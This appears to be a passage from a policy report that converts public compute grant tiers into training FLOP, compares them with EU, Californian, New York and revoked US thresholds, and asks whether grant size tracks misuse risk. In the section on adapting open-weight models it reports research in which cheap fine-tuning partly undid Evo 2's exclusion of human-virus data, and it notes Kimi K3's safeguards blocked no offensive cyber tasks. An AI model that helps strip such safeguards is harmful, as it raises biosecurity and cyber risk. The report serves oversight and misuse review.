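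The credit rate for an H100-hour seems to be similar across machines. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* directs requests for fewer than 11,250 H100-hours on the DeltaAI machine to Explore or Discover. If that figure corresponds to Discover's limit of 1.5 million credits, an H100-hour uses about 133 credits, close to Jetstream2's 128. An administrator could use 130 for a rough estimate today, but a misuse limit should apply when the researcher exchanges the credits, because the operator then knows the chip and the number of hours and can still refuse.

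### The tiers in FLOP

The table below converts the main tiers to FLOP at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. It assumes that researchers use ACCESS credits on Jetstream2's H100s and that the British and European machines have chips of the same class. On A100s, the same number of GPU-hours would give about 30% of the FLOP shown.

| Tier | Size of grant | Accelerator-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
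|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Up to 400,000 credits | 3,125 | 4.5 × 10²¹ |
| EuroHPC JU Playground | Apparently up to 5,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| ACCESS Discover | Up to 1.5 million credits | 11,700 | 1.7 × 10²² |
| AIRR Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10²² |
| ACCESS Accelerate | Up to 3 million credits | 23,400 | 3.3 × 10²² |
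| EuroHPC JU Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² |
| AIRR Open Access (closed) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 7.1 × 10²² to 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| INCITE, on Frontier | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 2 million to 8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| ALCC, current cap on Frontier | 2.0 million node-hours | 8 million | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| ALCC, 2024 cap on Frontier | 5.5 million node-hours | 22 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

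The table leaves out ACCESS Maximize, EuroHPC JU's Large Scale and the NAIRR pilot's start-up projects because they have no published caps to convert. The tiers in the table with the quickest decisions all stay below 10²³ FLOP. The big jump in compute is between the smallest and largest Open Access grants.

### An estimate for the whole NAIRR pilot

In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated how much compute the NAIRR pilot had allocated to AI projects. For each machine, the analysts divided the whole system's speed by its number of nodes or GPUs and multiplied the result by the time allocated. They counted about 3.3 million GPU-hours and node-hours, which they converted to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

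The 3.3 million hours in that total are not equivalent. Summit, the supercomputer that supplied 87.5% of the pilot's computing capacity, had six GPUs in each node, so one of its node-hours covered six GPU-hours. CSET's method accounts for this by converting each machine's hours separately. Multiplying the total by the speed of one GPU would give a meaningless answer.

CSET assumed full utilisation, which its analysts acknowledged is uncommon. At 40% utilisation, the total falls to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate also leaves out 750,000 of the 3.3 million hours, because the pilot had not assigned them to particular machines. If those hours delivered as much compute on average as the rest, the total at 40% would rise to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The utilisation assumption changes the estimate more than the missing hours do, though both effects are substantial.

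The choice of chip version also affects CSET's comparison with industry. Its analysts described the pilot's total capacity, 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, as equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. That count matches the speed of the slower PCIe card. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip, the same capacity equals about 3,800 H100s.

CSET's estimate covers the pilot's initial machines, and Summit was due to shut down in October 2024, so it is a poor guide to what the pilot offers now. Public grants have also grown quickly. At 40% utilisation, the largest grant in Britain's 2026 Open Access call would provide more training compute than CSET estimated for all the pilot's AI projects combined.

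### An error budget for a programme officer

An officer who has to decide which tier a request belongs in should know how far each assumption can move the answer.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse peak speed used for a dense run | 2 times too high | Use the dense figure for the planned precision |
| Speed of the fastest H100 used for the PCIe card | 1.3 times too high | Get the exact chip model from the operator |
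| 8-bit run treated as 16-bit | Up to 2 times too low | Ask for the precision on the form |
| 40% utilisation assumed when the real figure is 20% to 60% | Between 2 times too high and 1.5 times too low | Measure a short test run |
| Node-hours treated as GPU-hours | 4 times too low with four GPUs per node | Record the number of accelerators per node |
| Old credit exchange rate | 2 times too low after Jetstream2's 2024 price cut | Convert on the day of the exchange |
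| Granted hours that do no training | Too high, by an amount that varies | Check usage records afterwards |

Because these errors multiply, the possible range for a single grant is wide. For 50,000 H100-hours, the central estimate is 7.1 × 10²² FLOP. Slower cards at 20% utilisation would give about 2.7 × 10²², while the fastest version running 8-bit numbers at 60% would give about 2.1 × 10²³, nearly eight times as much. Both extremes are unlikely. Once the officer knows the chip and the precision, only utilisation is uncertain, and the range shrinks to a factor of three. The European Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate within 30%, and an officer would probably need results from a test run to match that. Applicants to the larger American tiers already supply performance measurements, so asking them for utilisation too would add little work.

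A grant produces less training compute than estimated when some of its hours go unused or are charged for idle resources. Under the Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that has used less than 10% of its hours by 1 November 2026 will lose a quarter of its remaining hours. According to ACCESS, DeltaAI charges for the resources a job reserves, so a job that needs one GPU but a lot of memory can use up several GPU-hours every hour. Jetstream2 charges half the usual rate for a virtual machine that the user has stopped but not put into storage.

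Some of the hours will also go to experiments that never become part of a finished model. The Commission lets developers leave out exploratory research when only its lessons carry over to the final model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, because narrower rules make it easy to hide parts of the work. Counting every granted hour suits grants better, because an officer sets the tier before anyone knows how the team will divide its hours between experiments and the final run, and the team could change its mind later.

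Counting every hour still leaves out compute used to train a model before the grant began. Suppose a team takes the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the Commission's example and adapts it with 1,000 H100-hours. The formula gives 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the grant, but the Commission's method also counts the original training, which makes the total more than 50 times larger. This error is much larger than anything in the table, so the form should ask whether the project starts from an existing model and, if so, which one.

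Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates, provided that developers itemise them and justify each assumption. A grant applicant could do this in a few lines that record the chip, precision, hours, utilisation and any starting model. But the programme should set the utilisation figure and use the same one for everyone. Otherwise an applicant just above a FLOP limit could get below it by promising to use the machine less efficiently.

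## Placing tier limits against legal compute thresholds

Lawmakers have already set several FLOP thresholds that a tier limit could use. The EU attaches duties to AI models at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York do so at 10²⁶. An American executive order, no longer in force, set a lower threshold for biology. Almost no public grant could reach 10²⁵ or more. A limit at 10²³ would divide the available grants roughly where Britain and Europe already divide them, although the European Commission didn't choose that figure as a sign of danger.

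### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, but its definition of such a model contains no FLOP figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The figure isn't legally binding, and the Commission allows exceptions above and below it. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions.

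Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can skip most of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

The AI Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, a general-purpose model above the threshold is "presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider can argue to the Commission that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk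 class.

The EU postponed many duties under the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue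 above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly analysis describes the smaller developers' transparency report as less stringent.

New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition from 1 January 2027. The governor has signed the bill that rewrote the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

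Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. Companies whose models exceeded these thresholds had to report their training plans, model security and safety test results to the federal government. They were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* lists it as defunct.

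The last column of the table again assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Status in late 2026 | What it triggers | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | In use, not binding | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | 70,000 |
| 10²³, mainly biological sequence data | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Reports to the federal government | 70,000 |
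| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 7 million |
| 10²⁶ | California SB 53 | In force | Transparency and incident reports; a risk plan for the largest firms | 70 million |
| 10²⁶ | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 70 million |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Reports to the federal government | 70 million |

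### Whole machines and single grants

A single job on all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in about 13 hours and 10²⁵ in about 54 days. Reaching 10²⁶ would take nearly 18 months.

In a full year, the machine provides about 48 million GPU-hours, or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, the total would just exceed 10²⁶. A British university could therefore train a model that meets the American definitions only if it had the entire computer for a year and ran it at about 60% utilisation, or switched to 8-bit numbers.

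The revoked order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them. The reporting threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Isambard-AI's peak is about a nineteenth of that.

No single British grant comes near 10²⁵ FLOP either. The largest in the *AI open access call*, 1.4 million GPU-hours, yields about a fifth of that. The round's whole budget of 8 million GPU-hours comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Frontier, the 20 million node-hours available to all ALCC projects together would yield about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

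The lower EU threshold is much closer to existing tier limits. Fast Lane ends and Open Access began at 50,000 GPU-hours, which on H100s comes to 71% of its 10²³ FLOP. This looks like a coincidence, because both programmes state their limits in hours rather than FLOP.

The match is also fragile because it depends on how the team trains. A 50,000-hour grant passes 10²³ FLOP if the team achieves 56% utilisation, or 40% when training in 8-bit numbers. An unusually efficient start-up could therefore cross the EU threshold on Fast Lane, after four working days of checks.

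### Where a limit could go

The most obvious choice is to use an existing legal threshold as the tier limit. At 10²⁶, the programme would review no grant with a published cap. At 10²⁵, it would review only multi-year projects near the caps on Frontier, such as an ALCC project that received the maximum in all three years. An administrator could cite a statute for either limit, but would review few or no proposals.

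A limit at 10²³ would cover more grants, including nearly the whole range of Open Access grants, INCITE awards and the bigger requests in EuroHPC JU's Large Scale tier. It would barely affect the quick tiers. The British round's budget could fund at most about 114 grants of that size, which would cap the specialists' workload.

The second option is a fixed fraction of a legal threshold. One-tenth of 10²⁵ FLOP is 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 700,000 H100-hours, and the British budget could cover at most 11 grants of that size. On Frontier, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 450,000 node-hours, just under the bottom of INCITE's usual range, so most INCITE awards would nominally exceed the limit. But Frontier also runs physical simulations, and a project's FLOP total is irrelevant if it won't train a model. Applicants should therefore state on the form whether their project will train one.

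Setting the limit at a fraction of the legal threshold also leaves a margin for error. In the unfavourable case from the previous section's error budget, 8-bit training at 60% utilisation, a grant provides three times the compute of the central estimate. Reviewing every grant that could produce a 10²³ model would therefore require a limit of about a third of 10²³, or roughly 23,000 H100-hours. The larger Fast Lane requests would exceed that limit, and EuroHPC JU would have to review them within the four working days it promises or give up that promise for them. An administrator who asks about numerical precision on the application form could use a higher limit.

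Heim and Anderljung proposed a fraction of state-of-the-art training compute instead. That amount changes whenever a company trains a larger model, whereas a legal threshold stays the same until somebody formally amends it. The programme may also have to estimate state-of-the-art compute from incomplete reports.

The third option is a lower limit for named fields, following the precedent of the revoked order. The EU's 10²³ mark would work poorly here because a model that generates only protein sequences doesn't meet its test for language, images or video, however much compute it takes. The order explicitly covered such models, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes the safeguards and tests that their developers would have had to report. Britain's Open Access call names engineering biology and medical research as priorities, so a grant above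 70,000 hours in either field could well be enough to train a model above the order's biological threshold.

Copying the order's ratio instead of its number would be a mistake, because almost every biology project would then need specialist review. The order's biological threshold was a thousandth of its general one. Applied to 10²³ FLOP, that ratio gives a biology limit of 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 70 H100-hours, or three days on a single GPU. Limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for most projects and 10²² or 10²³ for biology might be more workable. Some harmful work needs far less compute than any of these figures, so a field limit would still need other checks alongside it.

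The order identified the field by training data, which is easier to check than purpose because an officer can compare a list of datasets with the files a team loads onto the machine. The word "primarily" is a weak point, because a team that mixes genetic sequences with a larger quantity of ordinary text might fall outside the definition. A programme could avoid this problem by asking whether the project uses any such data and letting the reviewer decide how much it matters.

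| Limit (FLOP) | H100-hours | What it would catch among current grants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | No grant with a published cap |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | Multi-year projects near the Frontier caps |
| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | The largest Open Access grants; most INCITE awards on Frontier that train models |
| 10²³ | 70,000 | Nearly the whole Open Access range; INCITE; Large Scale requests above 70,000 hours |
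| One-third of 10²³ | 23,000 | All of the above, plus the upper half of Fast Lane |
| 10²², biology only | 7,000 | Biology projects using a full Gateway, Discover, Accelerate, Rapid Access or Fast Lane grant |

### Limits that loosen over time

A limit in GPU-hours permits more training compute as chips get faster, as it did with the move from A100s to H100s. At 40% utilisation, a successor only 1.4 times as fast as the H100 would take the same grant past 10²³ FLOP under the same rules.

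Differences between machines can have the same effect within one programme. UKRI now offers its 10,000-hour Gateway grants on either Isambard-AI or Zenith, a newer computer at Cambridge built with AMD. The forms and checks are the same for both machines, but an hour on one may not provide as much computation as an hour on the other. UKRI could fix this by setting the limit in FLOP and publishing the equivalent in hours for each machine. Staff would need to recalculate the hours only when the hardware changes, and applicants would still see the limit in the units they request.

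A fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding better ways to prepare data, design networks and run training. Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, and the differences compound. If better methods doubled the value of each operation every year, then after three years 10²³ FLOP would train a model that once needed 8 × 10²³. If the gain were fivefold a year, the equivalent would be 1.25 × 10²⁵, above the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

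To hold capability constant, an administrator would have to lower the limit to about 8,800 H100-hours in the first case and 560 in the second. That range is too wide for an automatic formula, so a yearly decision would be better. The programme could inform that decision with evidence most regulators lack, by testing the capabilities of some models that grantees trained just under the limit.

Lawmakers are likely to move their thresholds in the other direction. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its figure when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months, and experts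 and EU governments were urging an update. The Commission had not committed to one. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions so that they still cover models and developers at the frontier.

Raising these thresholds makes sense if the aim is to regulate the most advanced models. That reasoning doesn't apply to a misuse review, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is no safer when a competitor trains a better one. If a programme ties its limit to "the threshold in Article 51, as amended", an amendment unrelated to misuse could relax the programme's checks. Copying the number into the programme's rules, with a date, would be safer.

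A reasonable argument for raising the limit anyway is that a weaker model trained on a public computer may add little danger if anyone can download a stronger one. But that depends on what the two models can do in the field concerned, which an administrator can't determine from a FLOP count.

### Rules written for frontier developers

Lawmakers did not write these thresholds for university laboratories, and in several cases they deliberately excluded them. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a public compute programme that runs shared computers for universities there. The EU definition, reproduced in *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach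 the market. The American order's model-reporting duty applied to companies. An administrator who adopts a threshold without its exemptions would apply extra scrutiny to people whom legislators chose to exclude.

I don't think this objection defeats the idea, though it does weaken any claim that the law supports a particular tier limit.

The exemptions free academics from some legal duties, but a programme can still set conditions on its grants. It is giving away scarce computing time, so it can ask applicants questions first. Where the law exempts a laboratory, the programme may also be the only outside body that looks at the project before training starts.

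The thresholds are also the only agreed markers available. An administrator who invented a limit of 4 × 10²³, for example, would have to defend it to every applicant just above it. Pistillo and Villalobos call compute thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to sort models, and that simplicity is very useful on an application form. Under California's law, officials who review its definitions must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A tier limit does well on all three, because the programme knows the size of the grant before the first job runs and the operator's records show how many hours the team used.

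Agreement on a threshold is still weak evidence that danger begins there. The Commission describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, and it uses the figure to judge whether a model is general enough to regulate. Its working paper set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, which a full Gateway grant would have exceeded, but the final guidelines raised it tenfold. California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

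The EU threshold is useful under any theory of risk because it helps staff identify companies that may have legal duties. A European start-up that trains a language model with more than 70,000 H100-hours and then sells it will probably have duties under the AI Act, and a small company may not know this. If the application form already calculates training compute, staff can tell the company when they make the award.

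## Whether the size of a grant tracks its risk

Using grant size to decide who gets a misuse review makes sense only if larger projects tend to be more dangerous. They do when they train general-purpose models from scratch. The link is weaker for biological models, and it nearly disappears when a project starts from a model that someone else trained. A programme can still use grant size to judge how much its own computers would add to a harmful project, so size is worth keeping as one of several triggers for review.

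### Training biological models

Biologists train models on protein and DNA sequences much as AI companies train chatbots on text. These models can predict how a protein folds or what a mutation does, and some can design new sequences. Most of this work is ordinary biology and medicine, but a few of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, argues that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could carry out an attack, while some biological models could also make the worst attacks worse.

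Biological models need much less compute than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Compute figures exist for only a small subset and range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 could finish the smallest run in about four minutes. The largest used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier AI models.

The table below covers nine models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the figure for RoseTTAFold, which trained for four weeks on eight GPUs, and *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives the figures for the next three. According to Epoch AI, xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the biological threshold in the revoked American order by a factor of six.

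*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two versions of a genome model. Hopkins gives the compute for the larger version. The compute for the smaller one is an estimate based on its 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The ESM3 figure is half of Evo 2's, based on the ratio in Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*.

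EDEN's total comes from a company press release, AAP's *Basecamp Research launches world-first AI models for programmable gene insertion*. It looks plausible, since the usual rule of thumb gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens listed in *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Smallest tier that would cover it |
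|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 260 | ACCESS Explore |
| ESM2-150M | About 1.0 × 10²¹ | 700 | ACCESS Explore |
| AMPLIFY-120M | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1,100 | ACCESS Explore |
| ProtBERT | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 4,200 | EuroHPC JU Playground |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 1.0 × 10²³ | 71,000 | AIRR Open Access |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10²³ | 420,000 | AIRR Open Access |
| ESM3, largest version | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 770,000 | AIRR Open Access |
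| EDEN, 28 billion parameters | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | AIRR Open Access, at its maximum |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | INCITE |

A limit at 10²³ FLOP would catch the five largest models and miss the four smallest, but compute is a poor guide to which models are riskier. Epoch AI thinks that the supply of good data holds biological models back more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. For example, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding model, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from took decades to build and cost about $12 billion.

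Models built to predict one property are especially likely to fall below a size limit. Epoch AI found that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised ones. For this reason, *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* called compute controls impractical for most such models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* makes a similar point about reporting rules written with chatbots in mind.

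Public programmes can't count on developers to add safeguards themselves. Universities, the main users of public compute, produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database. Only 1.4% of the models other than frontier chatbots have any documented safeguards.

### Adapting an open-weight model

Suppose a team downloads a language model with 70 billion parameters and trains it further on one billion tokens of specialist text, roughly the length of several thousand novels. The compute is:

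6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, this takes about 300 H100-hours, or 3% of a full Gateway grant, the smallest grant offered in Britain. At the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $600.

Training such a model from scratch takes far more compute. According to *Apertus* (2025), pre-training an open model of the same size took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 16,000 times as much and more than three times the largest British grant. This ratio is extreme but not unheard of. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

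Fine-tuning usually changes how a model uses its general abilities without adding many new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest counting it towards legal thresholds only when it uses more than 15% of the original compute, which for Apertus would be about 710,000 H100-hours. Their rule makes sense for a regulator who wants to know when a company has in effect built a new general-purpose model. A misuse reviewer has a different concern, because a model can become more dangerous by improving at one narrow task.

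Fine-tuning can also weaken a developer's precautions. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and warned that later training might undo this. Righetti and colleagues found that it could, at least in part, for about $760 in total. Their version of the model was better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had trained on. On a smaller set of viruses it had not trained on, the improvement was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the misuse risk from this result low because other public models already do better.

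The project's low price is worrying for a programme that relies on grant size to judge risk. At $760, enough for 380 GPU-hours at $2 each, the project would have fitted under the $1,000 cap that the NAIRR Task Force planned for its startup requests.

### Running a model without training it

A project that only runs an existing model uses no training compute, so it would pass any limit on training compute. It still uses GPU-hours, but often not many. At about two operations per parameter for each token, processing 100 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 10 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, and at 5% utilisation the same job would take about 80 H100-hours.

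The harm such a project could do depends on which models are available to download. Developers have already used a great deal of compute to train quite small models. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly as much as the largest Open Access grant could supply.

The most detailed recent evidence on stronger models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with closed models, which users can access only through the developer. AISI concluded that the open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, compared with the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used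 outside data and covered more than cyber, estimated the gap at four to eight months.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that wasn't at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

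Each network run allowed up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimated from advertised prices that a full run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even the GLM-5.2 run costs the same as 23 GPU-hours at $2 each, which a grant in any tier would cover many times over.

These lags apply only to cyber capability, and AISI says they should not be used to infer anything about other abilities. They also may not last. AISI did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A later British and American test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, suggests that the newest open models still lag behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards did not block any of those tasks.

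Biological tools have usually required expertise to run, which offers some protection even when computing is cheap. RAND warns that AI agents may weaken this protection by choosing and operating the tools for people who lack the training.

### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns more from each hour of training than it would from ordinary data, so it can do more than an ordinary model whose own training used the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models in one comparison matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also cite a model called Orca that used a tenth as much compute as ChatGPT, and suggest that regulators allow for compute reductions of up to about tenfold.

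With a 60% saving, a full Gateway grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would do the work of 25,000. With a tenfold saving, it would do the work of 100,000, which is twice the maximum for Fast Lane and enough to pass the EU's 10²³ mark. The tenfold figure is an upper bound. Also, a model that matches a larger one on common tests may not match it on hard tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the most difficult cyber problems.

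A distillation project may also get the larger model's outputs before the grant begins, or through a paid service elsewhere. The programme would then supply computing only for training the smaller model.

### What size does tell a programme

Training a new model with frontier-level general ability still takes far more compute than any single British grant provides. If the main fear is that someone will use a public computer to build a general-purpose model more capable than any they could download, small grants are safe to ignore.

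A grant's size also limits how much someone can do with hours diverted from the stated project. The largest Open Access grant would cover about 4,700 fine-tuning runs like the 300-hour example. A user who doesn't train anything could make far more attempts at a task, and more attempts often give better results. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's designs improved predictably on one harmless task as they used more compute for the search. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run a model can make up for about a hundredfold reduction in its training compute.

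Carefully reviewing a large project would do more good than carefully reviewing a small one even if the two were equally dangerous, because refusing a grant prevents harm only if the applicant can't get the computing elsewhere. Almost anyone refused 300 GPU-hours could rent them for about $600. A team refused 1.4 million GPU-hours would have to find $2.8 million, and few research groups have that much to spend.

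### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Researchers have had much the same argument about legal thresholds. Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). One of her objections, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, is that many improvements greatly raise a model's performance without adding to its training compute, so a threshold doesn't count them. One example is using more compute when running a model.

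Lennart Heim, who had helped write GovAI's comment on NAIRR, and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and would use that closer look to decide what to do about them.

Even if Hooker is right about what it misses, a threshold could still be a useful first filter, provided there is another way to catch what gets through. EU law provides one by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold. A compute programme that doesn't ask small-grant applicants about misuse would have no equivalent.

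Later work has mostly added to the list of things that training compute leaves out. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that people could already use some existing models for harm, even though none had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶, and recommends paying more attention to data. Pistillo and Villalobos instead tried to repair the thresholds, with their 15% rule for fine-tuning and adjustments for distillation and for compute used to run the model. These repairs would help with large companies that stay just under a legal threshold, but not with the 300-hour project, which is far too small for any reasonable adjustment to matter.

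Another problem is that the filter catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. This matters less to a public compute programme than to a regulator, because the size of the programme's machines limits how many large grants it can make.

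Goemans, Altman and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, argued in *Position* (June 2026) that governance focused on the model itself is becoming less effective. They describe three ways to get more from a model without improving it: more compute when running it, better software around it, and access to restricted assets such as unpublished data on pathogens. For example, a new method for using extra compute let a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite evidence that specialist data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

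Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model still matters and want to add other kinds of oversight to the existing rules, not replace them. The same approach would suit compute grants. Unlike the EU's legal threshold, a tier limit can count every GPU-hour, including those spent running a model, so it would catch a very large project that does no training. But it would need another trigger for small projects.

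### Other triggers for review

Research field is the simplest alternative to grant size, but it is too broad. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of Epoch AI's database, and much of that work is ordinary drug discovery. If every biology project triggered a review, specialists would spend most of their time on harmless ones.

The type of data is more selective. Of the 1,009 biological models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Asking about pathogen data might pick out a few per cent of biology projects. It would also fit the evidence that data are the main bottleneck, which Righetti and colleagues consider likely but uncertain. They point to a proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, under which researchers would need identity accreditation and approval of their planned use to obtain the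 most worrying new datasets. Hopkins would go further and make compliance with such access rules a condition of using government-funded compute. The type of data would be much less useful for deciding when to check for cyber misuse, because any good general-purpose coding model has the relevant skills.

An officer can also ask which existing model, if any, the project will modify, which the officer needs to know anyway to estimate compute. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database started from another model, most often one of the ESM-2 family. A programme could keep a short list of models that always trigger a review, though somebody would have to keep it current. Hopkins thinks only a very small number of biological models pose risks comparable to those of frontier AI, and would use training data, generality and links to other tools, as well as compute, to choose which ones the government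 tests.

Asking applicants whether they plan to release the model's weights matters because the developer can't take them back after release. But ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot expect researchers to share their results, so many harmless applicants would say yes. The answer is most useful alongside another warning sign, such as a project that retrains a restricted model on pathogen data.

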